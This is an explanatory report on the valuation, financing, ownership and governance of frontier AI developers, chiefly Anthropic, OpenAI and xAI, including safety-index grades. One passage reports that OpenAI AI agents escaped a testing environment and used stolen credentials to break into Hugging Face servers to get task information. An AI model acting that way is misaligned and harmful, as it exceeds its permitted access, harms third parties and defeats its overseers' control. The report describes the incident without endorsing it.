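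This argument is weak because nobody can measure the 10%. If the chance is 20%, the big win alone justifies almost the whole price, even if Anthropic would be nearly worthless otherwise. If it is 5%, Anthropic must be worth about $1.2 trillion in the ordinary case to justify the price. An investor can defend almost any price by choosing the probability, and a year of good or bad sales would do little to prove them wrong.

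### Companies valued in the billions without sales

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, is the clearest evidence that investors don't require sales. In June 2026, Rolfes put its valuation at $32 billion and its revenue at $0. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a reported valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product.

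These companies had no sales, so their investors are paying for a few well-known researchers and the chance that they will build something valuable. If Safe Superintelligence had a 5% chance of being worth $2 trillion in ten years, and were otherwise worth nothing, its investors would earn an average return of about 12% a year. Most venture investors would want more than that for such a risky bet.

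These prices are weaker evidence of what investors are paying for in Anthropic or OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence's valuation is about 2% of Anthropic's at listing, and a few wealthy funds can afford to lose their whole stake in it. To be valued at $1.5 trillion, a company has to persuade many more investors, and most of them will want to see sales.

### The case that it is a bubble

Anthropic listed despite investors' fears of an AI bubble, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). There could be a bubble even if AI proves as useful as its developers hope, because their shares would be overpriced if most of the benefit went to others.

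That possibility is central to the doubts of Phalippou, a finance academic who values Anthropic at "under $1 billion". He deliberately gives no model for this figure, because he thinks nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to the company's distant profits, so a careful calculation would add little. He expects chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers to take much of the money, because developers must keep buying new equipment to stay competitive.

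Phalippou also doubts that any developer can keep its customers. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the four leading developers on Arena, a ranking of models by users' votes, where Anthropic led with 1,503. Claude users can export what the model has learned about them and take it to a competitor. He accepts that leaving is harder for a business that has built Claude into its own systems, but he does not think this ties it to Anthropic permanently. Khan expects such customers to stay and to keep paying more for the best model. Both think competition is intense, but they disagree about how long a lead lasts. A few more years of data on prices and margins should help settle this.

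Customers showed signs of resistance to AI spending in June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Damodaran notes that some businesses moved to cheaper open models in the third quarter. But any backlash was too small to stop Anthropic's sales growth, which continued in October.

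### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a chip maker or cloud company invests in a developer, and the developer spends the money on that investor's computers. Larch, the invented developer from the funding-round example, could do this with Alder, an invented cloud company.

1. Alder buys 100 million new Larch shares at $10 each, for $1 billion.
2. Larch spends that $1 billion on renting Alder's computers.
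3. Alder records $1 billion of sales. If running the computers costs it $600 million, it records a profit of $400 million.
4. Another investor later buys Larch shares at $20. Alder's stake is now worth $2 billion, and it records a gain of $1 billion.

Alder has reported $1.4 billion of profit but has $600 million less cash than it started with. It also owns Larch shares, but their value depends on Larch finding customers of its own. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since the computers exist and Larch uses them. Investors may still mistake Alder's sales for evidence of demand for AI, even though Alder supplied the money.

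Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $25 billion on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. The full $33 billion would cover at most a third of the promised spending.

Other suppliers also help finance their customers' purchases. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The notes cover Anthropic's rent on chips from Broadcom, and their 9% interest is added to the debt instead of coming due in cash.

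Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025, more than the $8 billion it had invested by then. If Alphabet's stake was worth $100 billion at the listing price, the rise to $114 a share on 4 December added about $38 billion, which a fall in the share price could erase.

Anthropic depends less on its suppliers' money than it used to. It spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By then, customers were therefore covering the computing bill. However, Rolfes estimated that two of its suppliers, Amazon and Google, could account for 15% to 30% of its revenue.

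### What Anthropic owes if sales disappoint

Anthropic's computing commitments have grown quickly. In September, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story published by KSL, counted $518 billion with six partners. Anthropic's October prospectus described seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully calculated that the company cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. The amendment of 10 November put all purchase and lease commitments, including those signed after September, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

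Some of these commitments may never have to be paid. When the total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of it could be terminated or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, AdValorem reports. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their $1.25 billion-a-month contract on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, cited by capefearadvisors. Anthropic's terms with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are firmer: it owes them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computers, although it pays only as they deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

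Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of business under contract but not yet delivered. It has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

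On a rough calculation, if Anthropic's annual sales stayed at $81 billion, it would take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030. It would owe $451.6 billion for computing. Its other costs would add nearly $100 billion if they stayed at their third-quarter level, excluding the donation charges. The shortfall of about $200 billion would use up most of the $250 billion in cash it held after listing. If sales instead fell by half and stayed there, the cash would run out in about three years unless Anthropic cancelled contracts or raised more money.

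So flat sales probably wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic before 2031, but its shareholders would lose heavily. With $81 billion of revenue, a 30% margin and a valuation of 25 times profit, it would be worth about $600 billion, 60% less than at its listing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the worst tenth of outcomes, so that it can pay its bills if demand falls short. Anthropic has taken on much of the $900 billion since then.

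A shortfall in sales could also hurt Anthropic's suppliers. If businesses were buying less AI, other developers would have spare computers too, and Anthropic would struggle to find anyone to take over its own. Amazon and Google would lose payments from Anthropic and part of the value of their stakes in it. Lenders have also put about $35 billion into a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt.

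### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

AI shares dropped in October on the news about OpenAI's revenue and again on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell close to 6% that day and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4%, according to *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026).

The falls are consistent with a bubble starting to deflate, but also with investors sensibly lowering their forecasts. In the reverse valuation, cutting expected growth from 25% to 20% a year lowers today's value by about a third. When the price depends so heavily on distant profits, new information about regulation or demand can justify a large fall even if the earlier price was reasonable.

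They are also indirect evidence about the developers. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares by 5 November, and OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Many of the shares that fell belonged to companies that build data centres or sell equipment for them. Damodaran separates both groups from the companies that sell AI products, and argues that investors have begun to do the same because the groups' interests are diverging. Cheaper chips, for instance, would hurt chip makers and help Anthropic.

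Anthropic's shares dipped below their listing price in late November, then rose 15.9% on 30 November, as AiSeek recorded. By 3 December they were trading at about $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Anthropic had published no new sales figures in that time. Investors were weighing news about AI and cryptography, which concerned what the models can do. The rise fits a bet on more capable AI better than a forecast of sales, but bubbles also produce sudden rises, and two weeks of trading is too short a period to tell whether this was such a bet or a bubble.

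## Who owns and controls each developer?

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November acquired a claim on its future profits but very little say in how it is run. The owner of an ordinary share receives part of any profit the company pays out and votes for the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. Founders who want to raise money without losing control can separate these rights by creating several classes of share.

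Suppose the founders of Larch, the invented developer, own 100 million of its 1 billion shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while every other share carries one. They would receive 10% of the profit but hold 1 billion of the 1.9 billion votes, or about 53%, which is enough to win any vote.

A developer's stated mission reveals little about who is in charge. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to benefit humanity, as Lévesque notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), but they have very different owners. It is more useful to ask, as Stokel-Walker does in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), who can say no when profit and the mission conflict. Managers might want to delay a profitable model because they think it is dangerous, or to release one against the advice of their safety staff. Different people may be able to overrule them in each case.

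### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes, and only Class A trades on the stock exchange.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
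| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the seven own about 1.7 billion shares, or 9% of the 18 billion fully diluted shares. So they have a claim on roughly a tenth of the profit and a majority of the general vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would reduce their combined stake to less than 2% but leave their 50.1% of the vote unchanged. New share issues can't dilute that vote either.

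The founders can use that majority only if at least four of the seven agree on how the Class F share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would let the other shareholders decide the outcome.

Amazon and Google have large financial stakes in Anthropic but no general vote. Their Class N shares become Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but that buyer would only share in the 49.9%. Any influence the two companies have over Anthropic comes mostly from the computing power and money they supply.

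Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. This affects who receives the profit but doesn't change who controls the company.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide who fills the other three seats. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although the founders helped select the original trustees.

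The S-1 explicitly denies the Trust's trustees any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Trustees can advise, but their real power is to choose the directors who supervise the managers.

They have used that power slowly. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 but did not announce that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The majority lasted 38 days, until the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps left the board on 22 May, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor who traced the appointments.

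The seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Three directors held Trust seats: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Liddell's Trust seat is an inference, because the announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares had elected the investor Yasmin Razavi.

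The vacancy mattered because, under the company's rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties. If the three directors in Trust seats had voted to halt a release and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei could have let the release go ahead. The rule did not apply when he had a conflict of interest, so it probably would not have helped him in a vote on his own dismissal. The trustees could have solved this by filling the seat.

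The choice of trustees matters too. In October the Trust had four members and one vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, whose appointment Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

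Before Stubbs joined, Kingston argued that the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the risk of losing control of an AI system. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz similarly concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Trustees can take expert advice, but a trustee choosing directors for their judgement about AI risk still needs some way to assess that judgement.

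### Overruling the Trust, and outlasting the founders

The Class F share has no vote on the seats held by the Trust's directors, so the founders cannot use it to remove them. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which carry votes on specified protections but not on ordinary business. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

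The founders therefore can't easily change the structure if employees side with the trustees, but they may succeed with employees' support. Employees also own ordinary shares and would gain from a higher share price, though many joined for the company's mission and might defend the Trust for that reason.

Even before the listing, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the Trust in 2023. The company has not publicly used any such provision, so how hard this would be in practice is unknown.

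The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. The Trust's share does not expire, so trustees would continue to choose most of the board, and no founders' bloc would fill the other seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust would then run Anthropic.

At that point the board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Only about a third of the directors would come up for election each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. The same story reports that if the Trust's share passed to someone outside the Trust, directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions.

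### Who could overrule Anthropic's managers?

If Anthropic's managers delayed a profitable model, the delay would probably stand. Public shareholders could not force a release, because they can't outvote the founders and a lawsuit would have to overcome the directors' legal duty to weigh the public benefit against profit. The board could order a release, but once all seven seats were full, it would need support from directors in Trust seats.

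Stopping a release is harder. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar he interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. A board can still give managers orders, and Anthropic's has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. But the directors would have to learn of the danger in time, and a majority would have to agree to stop the release.

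The trustees' remedy is slower still, because they would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule the managers. Anthropic must give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Such notice would help with the sale of a model to another company, but not necessarily with an ordinary launch to customers.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its investors

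OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019, with limits on how much investors could earn. In October 2025 it removed those limits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

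Stokel-Walker still put the Foundation's stake at 26% in November 2026, but new share sales should have reduced it. The pre-money and post-money valuations of OpenAI's spring funding round imply that existing shareholders kept about 86% of the company. Unless the Foundation received more shares, its 26% stake would have fallen to 22%. Microsoft's 27% would likewise have fallen to 23%.

The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, whatever the size of its stake, so dilution does not weaken its control. Microsoft has a similar stake but cannot appoint any directors.

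Microsoft's rights over OpenAI are commercial. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 the two companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, which allowed OpenAI to sell through other cloud providers. Microsoft can use its rights to put pressure on OpenAI in negotiations, but it cannot vote to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

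### The attorneys general's conditions

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to oppose the restructuring. They obtained several conditions in return:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
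- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's safety condition goes further than the usual law for public benefit corporations. Directors should give shareholders' returns no weight in a decision about safety. But they still have to agree that a decision is about safety, which may be disputed when a launch is worth billions of dollars.

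Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation has a similar conflict because the wealth it is supposed to spend on its mission depends on OpenAI's share price.

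Two directors are partly insulated from this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He was an original trustee of Anthropic's Trust and left it in 2024.

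### Who could overrule OpenAI's managers?

Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee has explicit power to halt the release, which on paper is a more direct check than Anthropic's. The Foundation could also replace the company's directors, who could dismiss Altman.

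Investors would find it difficult to overturn a delay. Neither Microsoft nor any other shareholder can replace the board, and the directors are not allowed to consider investors' returns if the delay is about safety. But investors could refuse to buy more shares, and OpenAI was still trying to complete a funding round in December.

Formal powers may not be enough to control a developer, because people without votes can defeat a board if the company can't operate without them. This happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. He was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto.

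The safety committee might fare better, because halting one release is a smaller step than removing a chief executive and because the attorneys general's agreement supports the committee. If Anthropic's trustees tried to replace its leadership, staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's that gave it a formal duty to the public. It had given up that status by May 2024, though this was not widely known until 2025. Musk merged xAI with his social network, X, in March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026.

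SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares. The deal valued SpaceX at four times as much as xAI, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. They and SpaceX's earlier investors now share both the profits from rockets and satellites and xAI's losses.

Musk remained in charge after the merger. Before SpaceX listed, his shares carried more than three-quarters of its votes, though he owned at most about half of the company. He is also its chief executive.

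So nobody inside SpaceX could reliably stop Musk. If he wanted to delay a Grok model, other shareholders could not vote to release it. Directors could object if he wanted to release one against safety advice, but he has the votes to replace them. Shareholders might sue, but usually only afterwards, and courts rarely overturn an ordinary product decision. He would still face limits from regulators, customers and staff, as any developer does.

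### Companies that fund AI from other businesses

Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft can fund AI with profits from advertising, retail or software, and their shareholders can't vote on AI separately from the rest of the business. The table gives approximate holdings in 2025 for the first three and the position at listing for Anthropic.

| Company | Founders with the largest holdings | Share of the company | Share of votes |
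|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 12% | Just over 50% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13% | 61% |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | 9% | 9% |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 9% | At least 50.1% on general matters |

Microsoft, like Amazon, gives each share one vote, and its largest shareholders are investment firms that hold shares on behalf of millions of savers.

Like Larch, Alphabet and Meta have founders who hold shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg also runs Meta, so, much like Musk, he can delay or release a model, and the other shareholders can't replace the directors without his votes. Alphabet's chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who is not a founder. If he delayed a Gemini model or insisted on releasing one, the founders, Page and Brin, could replace the board and have it overrule him if they agreed with each other.

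At Amazon and Microsoft, the board could overrule the chief executive. Shareholders could elect different directors, but many of them would have to organise around one decision about one product. That seems unlikely unless the decision badly hurt the share price.

None of these four companies is a public benefit corporation, but that doesn't oblige them to release every profitable model. Directors can usually defend a delay as good for the company in the long run, for instance because an accident would be expensive. The legal form matters more when someone offers to buy the whole company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the example of Twitter. Even if its directors thought Musk was the wrong owner, he argues, his 2022 offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of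 a public benefit corporation would have had more freedom to refuse.

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also own large stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI, but their stakes do not let them choose a majority of either board. A large stake is therefore poor evidence that Alphabet controls Anthropic or that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

### Developers outside the United States

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, built its early models with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer and runs DeepSeek, and he controlled about 84% of DeepSeek according to company records from early 2025. Its parent made money from trading, so DeepSeek did not need to sell shares to outside investors or make an early profit. Liang could hold back a model or release one over his staff's objections, and the other shareholders could not outvote him.

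Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By then, funds belonging to several Chinese cities had bought minority stakes in Zhipu, and MiniMax's backers included the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. A city's investment fund may want jobs and prestige as well as profit, but a minority stake does not by itself let it dictate what Zhipu releases.

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, separates profit from control, much as Anthropic's Trust does. A partnership of Alibaba's senior managers can nominate a simple majority of the company's directors, however few shares the partners own. But these partners are insiders with a financial interest in the company, while Anthropic's trustees are supposed to be outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic.

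The Chinese state sometimes obtains a board seat with a very small stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao AI models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The shareholding matters less than it would for a private investor, because the government can stop a release without a majority of the shares. Chinese rules require developers to register public AI services and submit them to a security assessment. The board seat might be more useful to the government for learning about plans early than for blocking them.

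In September 2025, ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral, the leading French developer, and gained a seat on its strategic committee. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, also holds a stake. Neither stake is large enough to give its owner control, so ASML or the French state would need the support of Mistral's founders or other investors to overrule the company's managers.

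## Do developers with different owners behave differently?

Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's Foundation and Elon Musk have very different formal powers. If those powers affect how a developer behaves, behaviour should differ between companies with different owners, or change when one company's ownership changes. Behaviour does differ in both cases, but most of the differences have other plausible explanations.

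### How outside reviewers grade the developers

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains:

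- **Risk assessment:** how well a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** how a company's published policy identifies risks and sets limits on them.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
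- **Governance and accountability:** legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models and incidents, and positions on regulation.

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains they knew best, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then across all six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

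| Company | Owners | Previous grade | July 2026 grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent, founders hold most votes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Listed, founder holds most votes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed, Chinese city funds hold minority stakes | D | D- | 0.88 |
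| Alibaba Cloud | Listed parent, managers nominate most directors | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | SpaceX, under Musk's control | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Private, under its founder's control | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Private, founders and outside investors | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic led five of the six domains. OpenAI led risk assessment, because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more outside testers. Both companies received a D+ for existential safety, the highest grade in that domain.

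An academic study used a narrower test, whether companies had kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, scored the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments covering subjects such as outside testing, security and watermarking. It used a detailed rubric based on the commitments and gave credit only for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero. That may partly reflect secrecy, since a company with good security has reason not to describe it. Musk's company, xAI, had not signed the commitments, so the study did not score it.

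### Do the scores line up with ownership?

At first sight, developers with different owners do behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only public benefit corporations among the nine developers, average 2.47, compared with 0.93 for the other seven.

But Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company, scored only 0.27 less than OpenAI, a smaller gap than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have parent companies in which one or two people hold most of the votes, yet their scores range from 2.01 down to 0.65. Founder-controlled companies can apparently have quite different standards, depending on the founder and the managers.

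One of the index's governance indicators is also whether a company's legal form puts safety ahead of profit, so a developer can score higher for its structure even if that structure doesn't change its behaviour. Without the governance domain, the average of the other five letter grades is about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. The order stays the same, but OpenAI is barely ahead of Google DeepMind.

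The five American developers have published safety frameworks, while the three Chinese developers and France's Mistral have not. California law has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, which explains this difference better than ownership does.

These grades also partly reflect how much companies disclose. The institute cannot check most of what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

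### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety* notes that the previous index used evidence collected up to 8 November. That index therefore mostly describes OpenAI under the old structure. The July edition covers the following seven months.

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, though its score was only 0.02 short of a C+. Its testing compared well with its rivals'. Reviewers criticised it for finishing outside tests only after staff had been using a model widely inside the company, but they knew this because OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. None of this looks like a sharp change after the restructuring.

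Some of the conduct that critics blame on investors began before OpenAI's restructuring. In April 2025, six months earlier, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones. Safety staff had also begun leaving, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI and resigned in May 2024. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported another round of public resignations in February 2026, but researchers left Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

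### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

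On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the same day that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

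The three fired researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied misconduct and worried that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

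Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems could still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

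OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In the statement, OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" after an investigation and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say what information they had mishandled.

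Both sides say the researchers had contact with people outside OpenAI, but they disagree about whether the researchers went beyond what their jobs allowed. An outsider would need to see the messages and OpenAI's rules to decide. Even if the researchers are right, the dismissals would not show that the new structure was responsible, because OpenAI had done something similar under the old one. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for an alleged leak. He says he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material.

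The dismissals could still affect safety work if the remaining staff become more reluctant to talk to evaluators. One sign would be METR reporting that OpenAI's employees had become less willing to answer its questions.

### OpenAI makes revenue its guiding measure

On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sent staff a memo naming "time-discounted revenue" as the company's "north star". *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the memo. Brockman asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. He no longer wanted them to pursue weekly users and other "proxy metrics", which bring in money only indirectly. He told them to plan about six months ahead instead of two years.

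Discounting means treating money that arrives later as worth less. At a hypothetical rate of 20% a year, a project that brings in $100 million after six months is valued at $91 million, and one that brings in the same amount after two years is valued at $69 million. A safety project that brings in no revenue is valued at zero whatever the discount rate, unless someone estimates the sales it protects by preventing an accident.

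The memo is the clearest sign of a link between ownership and OpenAI's priorities, because Brockman gave the coming listing as a reason, writing that OpenAI would face more scrutiny of its business metrics as a public company. But OpenAI had other reasons to want revenue soon. Its sales had stalled, its funding round was still unfilled, and it expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A private company in that position might have sent the same memo.

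OpenAI was replacing one commercial target, weekly users, with another, revenue. Brockman promised to keep funding long-term projects such as drug development, as well as research on the most capable models. Directors must still ignore shareholders' returns when they decide a safety question. But staff choose what to work on long before directors see the results, so a revenue target could reduce safety work without any director voting for it. The memo is two days old, so it has had no time to affect testing or staffing.

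### xAI before and after SpaceX bought it

xAI's grade fell from D to F between the two editions of the index, and SpaceX bought it in between, in February 2026. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

Much of xAI's trouble started before the rocket company bought it, so neglect by the new owner would not fully explain the fall. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which it published the following month. Around the New Year, some weeks before the purchase, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, on a large scale. Reviewers cited those images when they gave xAI a failing grade on current harms. The institute had also just added indicators on serious incidents and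 military use to that domain, so part of the fall may come from a change in what the index measures.

Staff departures followed the same pattern. Four of xAI's twelve co-founders left before the merger, and two more left within about ten days after it.

DeepSeek is a rough comparison. It had no merger like xAI's, but its grade also fell from D to F. The purchase is a poor test of what a new owner would do, because Musk controlled xAI before and after the sale.

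### Anthropic on the way to its listing

Anthropic's shares had been trading for 16 days by 5 December, which is too short to show any change in its testing, publications or staffing. The months before the listing are more informative, because a company may change its behaviour to prepare for new shareholders. Anthropic confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus on 1 June.

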